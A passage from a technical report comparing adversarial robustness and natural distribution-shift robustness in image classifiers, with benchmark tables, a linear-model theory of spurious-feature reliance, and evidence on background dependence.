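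The correlations show the same split. Taori and colleagues left out the standard models and correlated effective robustness to PGD attacks with effective robustness to each natural shift. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.70 for the two tests on neighbouring video frames, but −0.04 for ImageNetV2 and −0.19 for ObjectNet. Models that resist attacks therefore tend to be stable under small natural changes, but their resistance is nearly useless for predicting how well they will do on a new collection of photographs.

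ImageNet-A can't show whether adversarial training improves these networks' accuracy on natural shifts. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and the adversarially trained ResNets all have lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50.

### Paintings, toys and sketches

Adversarial training does best on ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions. Taori and colleagues tested a network trained against PGD, with extra layers that smooth its internal signals (feature denoising). It scored 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points above its ordinary counterpart.

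Hendrycks and colleagues, who built ImageNet-R, got the opposite result. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 31.4% of the renditions correctly, compared with 36.1% for the ordinary network. This is probably because the network was poorly trained. It was trained with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and its clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 53.8%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which presents a later benchmark called ARES-Bench, includes a ResNet-50 trained at the same budget with a clean accuracy of 66.1%. This network scored 40.3% on ImageNet-R, against 35.4% for the ordinary one. Both adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between photographs and renditions than ordinary networks do, but the first had too low a clean accuracy to beat the ordinary network on renditions.

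Adding attacked images to the training data need not lower clean accuracy. AdvProp, which does this, produced the model with the highest ImageNet-R accuracy among those without extra data, 57.8%. In Taori and colleagues' list, EfficientNet-B6 scores 84.8% on ImageNet with AdvProp and 84.1% without it. Its average accuracy over all corruptions rises from 63.4% to 68.7%, and its average under four PGD attacks from 34.3% to 50.7%. But those attacks are weak, with budgets of at most 2/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$, and an average over several attacks is not a worst case, so these results are little evidence of robust accuracy at 4/255. On ImageNetV2, AdvProp moves the same network only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.8 points above the line.

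### Why two large studies disagreed about synthetic robustness

Hendrycks and colleagues called their results clear evidence against Taori and colleagues' view that robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carries over to natural ones, but the two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do.

Hendrycks and colleagues got their best results by combining two kinds of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes the image through a second network that normally reproduces or sharpens pictures, but with that network's weights and internal signals randomly damaged. The output shows the same object with odd textures. Together, the two methods raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 36.1% to 46.8% on ImageNet-R and from 41.3%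 to 48.3% on 1,000 real blurry photographs, while leaving its clean accuracy almost unchanged.

The same methods did little for other kinds of shift. On a dataset of shop fronts, an ordinary network trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on unshifted data and 56.7% on pictures from France. The French error rate was 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. On clothing photographs with changed viewpoint, zoom, size or occlusion, no method gained more than its improvement on unshifted data would explain.

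When Taori and colleagues added the combined method to their collection of models, a ResNet-50 scored 10.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R and 0.1 points below it on ImageNetV2. So the two groups agree on what happens on each test set, but differ in which test sets they generalise from. Augmentation that scrambles texture helps when the new images have different textures or less fine detail. French shop fronts differ in their architecture, and scrambling texture doesn't teach a network what those buildings look like.

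A correlation between two test sets also doesn't mean that training for one will improve results on the other. Earlier work had found that robustness across neighbouring video frames was closely correlated with accuracy on images with altered colours. Taori and colleagues tested this with a network trained on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1 point on such images, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, but by 18 points on the video frames, compared with 19. The earlier correlation probably arose because more accurate models do better on both tests.

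### Larger training sets

In Taori and colleagues' study, training on much more data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were about 1.5 points above, and a very large EfficientNet that also used 300 million images from Google was 1.1 points above. The EfficientNet was the best case in the study, and the extra data reduced its drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. On ImageNet-R, the gain from extra data was as large as 29.1 points.

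The amount of data alone does not explain the benefit, because a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google images was 0.2 points below the line on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues attribute the gains to more diverse data, but leave open when and why extra data helps.

The large gains on ImageNet-R may have a simpler explanation. ImageNet's collectors told annotators to exclude drawings and paintings, but Instagram has many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on 14 million labelled images from the wider ImageNet collection raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on renditions by only 1.1 points. Pretraining on Instagram pictures raised a larger network's accuracy from 42.5% to 75.8%. If the Instagram set contains many renditions of the same objects, ImageNet-R is barely a shift for that network. Neither group could check this because neither had the training images. The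 gains are therefore weak evidence that big datasets make networks robust to things they have not seen.

### Corruptions and spatial frequency

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raises accuracy under noise but lowers it in fog and under reduced contrast. On ImageNet the gain under noise seems to disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues tested their adversarially trained ResNet-50 on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and it did worse than the ordinary network on 13 of them, including all three kinds of noise. The table gives error rates on some of these corruptions as a percentage of AlexNet's.

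| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 91 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 89 | 86 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 72 |
| Fog | 66 | 118 |
| Contrast | 71 | 111 |

Most of the contradiction disappears after accounting for clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network scores 53.8% on clean images, slightly below AlexNet's 56.5%, which makes AlexNet a fair comparison. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors than AlexNet under noise, blur and pixelation, but more in fog and at low contrast. Adversarial training therefore improves effective robustness to noise and blur on ImageNet, but an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 still classifies more noisy images correctly than an adversarially trained one.

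The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on real blur. It classified 28.4% of the 1,000 blurry photographs correctly, compared with 41.3% for the ordinary network. Accuracy falls further when adversarial training uses a larger perturbation budget, at least in Taori and colleagues' list, where average accuracy over all corruptions is 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 32.4% after training at 4/255 and 23.9% at 8/255.

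Taori and colleagues also saw adversarially trained networks lose accuracy at low contrast, and noted that *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, had already reported this. The explanation for this loss treats an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry its broad areas of light and dark and much of an object's overall shape. High-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp detail.

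1. Attacks with a small budget mostly add high-frequency patterns.
2. A network trained against them learns to give less weight to high frequencies and more to low ones.
3. Blur removes high frequencies, and noise drowns them out, since photographs contain little energy there. Both leave the low frequencies largely intact, so this network loses less than an ordinary one of equal accuracy.
4. Fog and reduced contrast change the low frequencies. The network now depends on these more heavily, and has less else to go on.

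Liu and colleagues tested the second step directly. They removed the high frequencies from each image with a low-pass filter, then widened the filter's band until the network classified the image correctly. Writing $f_c(x_i)$ for a bandwidth at which image $x_i$ is classified correctly, and $N'$ for the number of images the network gets right without a filter, they define

$$f_{\text{bias}}=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N'}\min f_c(x_i).$$

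A low value means the network can work with low frequencies alone. Adversarial training reduced the value from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B, a transformer. The value fell in every architecture tested.

This supports the idea that adversarially trained networks rely more on low frequencies, and it fits their good results on drawings, which lack photographic texture. It does not test the fourth step, because the experiment did not alter the low frequencies. Frequencies also do not explain everything in the table. Defocus blur and glass blur both remove fine detail, but the adversarially trained network gains 3% relative to AlexNet on one and 14% on the other.

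### The trade-off within one architecture

ARES-Bench compares 55 ImageNet models, many of them in pairs that share an architecture but were trained differently. For the models they adversarially trained themselves, Liu and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps. They also tested on ImageNet-Sketch (50,000 black-and-white sketches) and ImageNet-V (10,000 images of objects from viewpoints that an algorithm chose because classifiers fail on them). ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network, and Swin and ViT are transformers. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first after ordinary training and then after adversarial training. For corruptions, it gives 100 minus the average error relative to AlexNet, so higher is still better.

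| Test set | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 → 66.1 | 83.8 → 77.1 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3 → 53.0 | 73.7 → 64.9 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 61.6 → 60.4 |
| ObjectNet | 17.9 → 9.1 | 26.3 → 16.5 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-V | 12.5 → 7.5 | 19.9 → 11.5 | 20.2 → 11.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.4 → 40.3 | 51.3 → 56.8 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
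| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 38.2 → 43.6 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 23.7 → 35.7 |
| Corruptions | 23.3 → 15.3 | 53.2 → 38.8 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and natural robustness trade off against each other within an architecture. Their table supports this for photographs, where every network loses accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V. But their summary figure overstates the trade-off, because it averages ten test sets that include ImageNet itself, ImageNet with revised labels, and ImageNetV2. For ResNet-152, the average falls from 38.0 to 35.8 over all ten sets, but only from 21.5 to 20.9 over the other seven. ConvNeXt-B falls further than ResNet-152 over those seven, from 35.3 to 29.0. Any such average also depends on the mix of test sets, and adding a few more collections of drawings would turn the fall into a gain for some networks.

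Adversarially trained networks do worse on shifted photographs in large part because their clean accuracy is lower. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B scores 77.1% on ImageNet, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-101 at 77.3%. They are also close on ImageNetV2, at 64.9% and 65.7%. On ImageNet-R the ConvNeXt is far ahead, with 56.8% against 38.7%. It is slightly behind on ObjectNet (16.5% against 19.1%) and on unusual viewpoints (11.5% against 13.6%), although it has the more modern architecture. The two networks differ in more than their training, so the small gaps are weak evidence. The overall pattern agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks lie near the line on ImageNetV2 and far above it on renditions.

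ViT-B is the exception in the table. It loses a little accuracy on most photograph datasets, but gains some on corruptions and a great deal on renditions and sketches. Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT's design builds in fewer assumptions about images, and that attacked images make up for this by acting as extra training data. The ordinary ViT-B is also a weak baseline, eight points below ConvNeXt-B in clean accuracy. Pretraining the same network on the wider ImageNet collection, with no attacks, gives 84.6% on ImageNet, 27.4% on ObjectNet, 56.8% on ImageNet-R and 43.0% on sketches. All four scores are higher than the adversarially trained version's, so if the only aim is accuracy on shifted data, more data helps ViT more than attacks do.

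All of these architectures date from 2022 or earlier. The newer ones, ConvNeXt and Swin, reach much higher robust accuracy than ResNet-50 (about 57% instead of 34% under AutoAttack at 4/255) and are also more accurate on new photographs, but training them against attacks still lowers their accuracy on those photographs. Results for images may not hold for other kinds of data. In audio, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that training against attacks helps.

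### From robustness to shifts to robustness to attacks

Training a network to handle corruptions can make it accurate on shifted data but leave it with very low accuracy under attack. The first version of *OODRobustBench* by Li and colleagues lists two such CIFAR-10 models alongside models built to resist attacks. It measures accuracy under shift as the average of accuracy on natural shifts and accuracy on corruptions, weighted equally, and uses $\ell_\infty$ attacks on in-distribution images.

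| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffenderfer et al., trained for corruptions | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.00% |
| Kireev et al., trained for corruptions | 94.8% | 80.4% | 0.16% |
| Bai et al., built to resist attacks | 95.2% | 79.1% | 69.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.7% |

The two models trained for corruptions have the lowest robust accuracy of the 262 models. Models trained to resist attacks have a moderate loss in accuracy under shift by comparison. TRADES is 17 points below the best model in the table, and the model by Bai and colleagues is less than five points below it. These models differ in architecture and training data, so the differences in accuracy do not measure the effect of the training goal alone. But the gap between 1% and 70% robust accuracy is too large for architecture and training data to explain.

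The geometry of the decision boundary explains the asymmetry. A network can score well on corrupted images if it is right about changes in most directions from the original image, but an attacker needs only one direction that causes an error. The flat-boundary formula implies that even a network that rarely errs on noisy images can misclassify an image close to the original.

Training on some corruptions does help against weak attacks. Taori and colleagues report average accuracy under the four weak PGD attacks for ResNet-50s trained on individual corruptions. The ordinary network averages 21.5%. Training on Gaussian noise raises this to 43.9%, and training on JPEG compression to 38.3%, while training on fog or contrast lowers it to about 17% and training on motion blur to about 15%. This fits the frequency explanation, because noise forces a network to discount fine detail and fog does not.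 However, training on noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression together raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 42.1% to 51.8% but gave only 22.9% under attack, so a network can improve on corruptions while gaining little resistance to attacks.

Training on several natural domains does not protect a network against attacks either. In the PACS experiment of Alhamoud and colleagues, the standard network had almost no robust accuracy.

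## Why training against attacks can increase reliance on spurious features

Adversarially trained networks do worse on new photographs partly because their clean accuracy is lower. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) proposed a further reason, which is that training against attacks can move weight from features that determine the label to features that merely correlate with it. This lowers accuracy when the correlation breaks. They derived the effect in a linear model, then looked for it in image classifiers that use backgrounds. In the linear model, the effect is clear for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but depends on the features for ℓ∞ attacks. For that model, they also assume that ordinary training ignores spurious features, which is doubtful for neural networks.

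### The linear model

The model predicts a number instead of a class. An input $X$ consists of $m$ features with a joint Gaussian distribution, mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The label is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\rm opt}\rangle+W,\qquad W\sim N(0,\sigma_w^2),$$

where $\theta^{\rm opt}$ holds the true weights and $W$ is noise. The features fall into two disjoint groups, core and spurious, and the true weights of the spurious features are zero. A spurious feature can still correlate with the label through the core features, but it adds no information to someone who already knows them.

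A trained model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$. With unlimited data and no attacker, the weights with the lowest squared error are $\theta^{\rm opt}$, so ordinary training gives the spurious features no weight. Adversarial training minimises a different loss:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2\Big].$$

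### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 replaces the attacker in this loss with a penalty on the weights. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Before the attack, the error is $r=Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle$. The attack changes it by $\langle\delta,\theta\rangle$, which Hölder's inequality limits to $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ in absolute value. Here $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm, with $1/p+1/q=1$.
2. The attacker can reach this limit and choose the sign that makes the error larger. The inner maximum is therefore $(|r|+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$.
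3. Since $X$ and $W$ are Gaussian, $r$ is too, with mean zero and variance
$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\rm opt})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\rm opt})+\sigma_w^2.$$
Its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, where $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$.
4. Expanding the square and averaging gives $\sigma_\theta^2+2c_1\epsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$. With $c_2=1-c_1^2$, this is

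$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=c_2\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

The loss is convex, so numerical minimisation finds the global minimum. The loss depends on only two quantities, the ordinary error $\sigma_\theta$ and the largest change $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ that an attacker can cause in the prediction. Giving weight to a spurious feature raises the ordinary error but can lower the largest change an attacker can cause.

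Whether training against attacks increases reliance on spurious features depends on the attack's norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the effect of an ℓ2 attack depends on the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is smaller when the same total weight is spread over more features. An ℓ1 attack is most effective when it changes only the feature with the largest weight, so its effect depends only on that weight. An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by the full $\epsilon$, so its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, and spreading a fixed total over more features doesn't reduce it.

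### An example with two features

The following example is invented for this report. It has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and $\epsilon=0.5$. The table compares the true weights with the weights (0.8, 0.2). The last row triples the spurious feature and divides its weight of 0.2 by three, which leaves predictions on unattacked inputs unchanged.

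| Attack | Largest change in prediction, (1, 0) | Largest change, (0.8, 0.2) | Loss, (1, 0) | Loss, (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.340 | 0.289 |
| ℓ2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.340 | 0.302 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.340 | 0.405 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature scaled up | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.340 | 0.325 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the mixed weights raise the unattacked squared error from 0.010 to 0.026, but they weaken the attack enough to lower the total loss. Some of this gain comes from smaller weights, since a model that uses only the core feature can also lower its loss by shrinking its weight. The lowest loss for that model is 0.322, at a weight of about 0.93. The mixed weights give a lower loss than this, so the spurious feature provides an additional benefit.

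If the correlation vanishes at test time, the mixed model's unattacked squared error rises from 0.026 to 0.09, while the core-only model's stays at 0.01. Half of the 0.08 difference comes from the reduced core weight and half from the weight on the feature that is now irrelevant. The mixed model also loses its advantage under attack, with an ℓ2 loss of 0.457 against 0.340 for the core-only model. Robustness on the old data gives no protection here because breaking the correlation moves some inputs further than any fixed budget, which puts the shift outside the ∞-Wasserstein ball.

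This result seems to conflict with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which attributes vulnerability to non-robust features, patterns that correlate with the label but that an attacker can alter to mislead the model. If those patterns are spurious, training against attacks should reduce reliance on spurious features, but other spurious features are hard to attack. For example, a lake behind a duck is spurious, and a small change to the pixels won't remove it. Fine markings on the feathers, by contrast, may be core and easy to alter. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the spurious features they study may differ from those in the earlier work.

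### How far reliance grows

Theorem 1 does not say how much weight the spurious features receive. For ℓ2 attacks, Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, had already found the form of the best weights:

$$\theta^*=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\theta^{\rm opt},$$

where $\lambda$ grows with the budget. For two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight is then

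$$\frac{\rho\lambda}{1-\rho^2+\lambda}.$$

The ratio is zero when $\lambda=0$ and rises towards $\rho$, which proves that reliance increases in this case. In the invented example, the best weights at $\epsilon=0.5$ are about (0.80, 0.15), with a loss of 0.292. As the budget approaches 1.6, the ratio approaches 0.8 while both weights shrink to zero. Beyond that budget, the best model's output does not depend on its input.

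The effect occurs only when the core and spurious features are correlated. In Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, the features are uncorrelated, and the best trade-offs between ordinary and adversarial error only shrink the true weights by a common factor. Small attack budgets may also have little effect. Xing and colleagues show that if the labels contain no noise, the weights do not change below a certain budget, which would be about 0.48 in the example. With noise, any budget changes them, but at $\epsilon=0.1$ the spurious weight is only about 0.02.

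Moayeri and colleagues studied larger cases by minimising the loss numerically. They used two core and three spurious features, and measured reliance by the norm fraction over spurious features:

$$\mathrm{NFS}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i^2}{\sum_j\theta_j^2},$$

where $S$ is the set of spurious features. A parameter $\eta$ controls the correlations. At $\eta=0.5$, each spurious feature has a correlation of about 0.55 with each core feature. The NFS rose with the budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the models ignored the spurious features until the researchers scaled those features up.

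Under ℓ1 attacks, the NFS stopped rising when it reached the fraction of features that are spurious, which is three fifths here. The penalty depends only on the largest weight, so the other weights can grow to the same size without increasing it. At large attack budgets all weights become equal, and the NFS is $(m-c)/m$ with $c$ core features out of $m$. Moayeri and colleagues found plateaus matching this formula with four and with ten core features and various total numbers of features. At the plateau, the NFS depends on how many of the features are spurious, regardless of how informative each one is.

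One weakness of the NFS is that it depends on the units of the features. In the invented example, tripling the spurious feature and dividing its weight by three lowers the NFS from 5.9% to 0.7%, although predictions on unattacked inputs stay the same. The NFS is also a share, so it can be high even when all the weights are tiny.

In a further simulation, Moayeri and colleagues measured the damage caused by a distribution shift. They trained one model on the core features alone and another on all features, then added random noise to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. The model trained on all features was consistently more vulnerable, whether its loss before the shift was higher or lower than the core-only model's. This direction is unsurprising because the shift cannot affect a model that uses only core features, but the simulation shows how large the damage can be.

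### The condition for ℓ∞ attacks

For ℓ∞ attacks, Moayeri and colleagues say that models come to rely on spurious features only when those features have a larger scale than the core features. A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight for the same effect on the prediction, so an attacker can change the prediction less by perturbing it. In the two-feature example the threshold is higher, and the spurious feature's scale must be more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the core feature's. Below that, each unit of weight on the spurious feature reduces the error too little to offset the penalty.

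A spurious feature with the same scale as the core features can still attract weight if it partly replaces several of them at once. In another invented case, two independent core features have true weights of 1, and one spurious feature has a correlation of 0.7 with each. All three have variance 1, and the noise and budget are as before. The true weights (1, 1, 0) have an ℓ∞ loss of 1.170, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) has a loss of 0.934. Moving weight to the spurious feature lowers the sum of the weights from 2 to 1.7.

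The condition also depends on core and spurious features occupying separate parts of the input, an assumption that Moayeri and colleagues list as their first limitation. They note that it may fail for features such as the colour of an image. Suppose the input consists of two pixels, one equal to the sum of the core and spurious features divided by √2 and the other to their difference divided by √2. This is a rotation of the two-feature example, and rotations do not change ℓ2 lengths, so every ℓ2 result stays the same. The ℓ∞ result reverses, even without rescaling, and the core-only model now has a higher loss (0.623) than the mixed model (0.492). When features overlap in this way, their relative scale is not enough to determine the effect of ℓ∞ training. The theorem does not cover features that overlap nonlinearly.

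### Limited data and a different baseline

The second stated limitation is that the theorem uses the average loss over the whole distribution, which amounts to unlimited data. This matters more than the first limitation because unlimited data makes ordinary training ignore the spurious features.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues analysed the same kind of training on a finite set of examples in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023). The penalty again involves the dual norm. On records of 442 diabetes patients, training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same weights as the lasso, a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many of them to zero. Training against ℓ2 attacks resembled ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights and spreads the weight across features.

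When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, up to a threshold attack budget, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. For ℓ2 attacks, ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same solution. Training with a small ℓ2 budget therefore gives the spurious features as much weight as training without attacks.

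The simplest case is a single training example with a core feature of 1, a spurious feature of 0.8 and a label of 1. Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives weights of (0.61, 0.49), and ℓ2 training gives the same weights for any budget below 1.28. ℓ∞ training with a budget below 1 gives weights of (1, 0), because these have the smallest sum of absolute values among all weights that fit the example exactly. ℓ∞ training therefore removes the reliance on the spurious feature, but only because the core feature is larger. If the spurious feature were larger, it would receive all the weight.

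This may help explain a result that Moayeri and colleagues leave open. Some of their networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks relied less on spurious features than ordinary networks did, which cannot happen in their theory because the ordinary model's reliance is already zero. Javanmard and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on ordinary error similarly depends on the amount of data. Adversarial training reduced this error when there were few examples relative to the number of features and increased it when there were many.

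More data may not be enough to make neural networks ignore spurious features. A theorem in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a two-layer convolutional network that learns the spurious feature quickly early in training, while its response to the core feature barely changes. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that easy spurious features slow the learning of core features even with infinite data, and that networks retain the spurious features after learning the core ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies the same preference when the label follows an exclusive-or rule, which no linear model can represent. All three papers study ordinary training, and they suggest that networks, unlike the linear model, already rely on spurious features before attacks are introduced. Training against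 attacks could then increase or reduce that reliance.

### Classification, and when attacks can help

A similar condition on scale applies to classifiers. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The best classifier under an ℓ∞ attack is also the best without one only if all features that the ordinary classifier uses have means of the same size $c\ge\epsilon$, and the features it ignores have means no larger than $c$. Otherwise, the loss of clean accuracy is at most of order $\epsilon^2$ for small attack budgets $\epsilon$. That bound applies only to in-distribution data, and the loss can be larger after a shift. In the two-feature regression example, the mixed weights add 0.016 to the squared error before the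 shift and 0.08 after it.

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) most directly challenges a general trade-off. In its model, the spurious feature agrees with the label for a share $\zeta$ of the training data, and both features are noisy enough that even the best linear classifier for the training data uses the spurious one. Wang, Pan and Wang train a classifier, perturb the data once using its gradients, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

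Training against either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy on this test when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature separates the classes better than the core feature. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations can improve accuracy when the correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature separates the classes better.

A small calculation suggests why retraining against ℓ∞ attacks can favour the core feature. Suppose each feature has a mean of 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it disagrees. If the core feature always agrees and the spurious feature agrees 75% of the time, their average signals are 2 and 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 reduces each signal by 0.1, which is 5% of the core signal and 10% of the spurious signal.

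Wang and colleagues computed their theoretical results with a perturbation budget of only 0.01, while the feature means were between 0.5 and 3. Their theory also simplifies training by perturbing the data only once, but standard adversarial training of linear classifiers on synthetic data showed the same pattern. They did not test real images, where it is hard to measure how well each feature separates the classes. Without that measurement, the theory cannot predict whether ℓ∞ training on a given set of photographs will increase or reduce reliance on the background.

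## Evidence from image classifiers that lean on backgrounds

Theory doesn't determine how much a real network depends on the background of a photograph, so researchers estimate it by altering the background and leaving the object unchanged. Moayeri and colleagues did this with 20 adversarially trained networks. Those trained against ℓ2 attacks depended on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did in almost every test, while the results for those trained against ℓ∞ attacks were mixed.

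The 20 networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s that another group had trained on ImageNet and published. Each size has one network for each of five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the ResNet-50s. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 75.8%.

| ℓ2 budget | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74.1% | 0.5/255 | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.2% | 1/255 | 72.1% |
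| 1 | 70.4% | 2/255 | 69.1% |
| 3 | 62.8% | 4/255 | 63.9% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 8/255 | 54.5% |

### Corruptions compared with ObjectNet

The corruptions in ImageNet-C damage object and background alike, so a background that hinted at the right class still does. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects in people's homes, often away from their usual surroundings, which breaks many of the associations between background and class. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on the shifted data by its ImageNet accuracy to account for the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks. This ratio was roughly the same for all networks on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training harms robustness to natural shifts only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

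Their ImageNet-C figures cover noise, blur and digital effects but leave out weather corruptions, including fog, on which adversarially trained networks do especially badly. The omission probably matters little. Taori and colleagues averaged over all corruptions and found that an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 55% of its ImageNet accuracy, while versions adversarially trained at 4/255 and 8/255 keep 52% and 50%.

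The ObjectNet result is harder to interpret because more accurate networks tend to keep a larger share of their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, even without adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, an ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 24% and an ordinary ConvNeXt-B keeps 31%. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-B's share to 21%, but it also lowers its ImageNet accuracy to about that of an ordinary ResNet-101, which keeps 25%. If the ResNet-101 is a fair comparison, lower ImageNet accuracy explains about two thirds of the fall. For ViT-B, the share is 17% with or without adversarial training.

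ObjectNet's collectors also varied rotation and viewpoint. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B trails the ResNet-101 by a similar margin on the unusual viewpoints of ImageNet-V. Viewpoint could therefore account for some of the loss on ObjectNet, so the dataset alone can't show that backgrounds are responsible.

### Noise on the object or on the background

A more direct test adds noise to one region of an image at a time. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset for this purpose that groups images from 20 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones and includes a mask outlining the object in each image.

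1. Add Gaussian noise inside the mask only, and measure how far accuracy falls.
2. Add the noise outside the mask only, and measure the fall again.
3. Subtract the second fall from the first.
4. Normalise the difference, because a network that noise barely affects can't show a large difference, however much it favours one region.

Suppose noise on the object lowers one network's accuracy by 35 points and noise on the background lowers it by 10, while a second network loses 25 and 20 points. Before normalisation, the score is the object drop minus the background drop. The first network scores 25 and the second scores 5, so the second depends relatively more on the background. The normalised score is called relative foreground sensitivity.

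*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) adapted the score to Salient ImageNet-1M, whose masks mark the core regions of ImageNet pictures, and called the new version relative core sensitivity. The test uses 226,000 images from 985 classes and leaves the network unchanged. Testing on RIVAL10, which has only ten classes, requires researchers to train a new final layer first, and the score depends partly on that layer.

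In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, both scores fell as the ℓ2 budget rose. For networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the score fell on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. They suggest that feature scale explains the difference, because their theory predicts that ℓ∞ training favours spurious features only when those features have a large scale. Salient ImageNet-1M has a thousand classes, and many backgrounds suit several of them, so a small change can make a background fit the wrong class. RIVAL10 has ten classes whose backgrounds differ widely, so the change must be larger. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the scale of any background, and the new final layer for RIVAL10 might also account for some of the difference.

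Low core sensitivity does not necessarily mean poor accuracy under distribution shift. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* reports that transformers have lower core sensitivity than ResNets, yet in Liu and colleagues' benchmark the transformer Swin-B is more accurate on ObjectNet than ResNet-50.

### Swapping backgrounds

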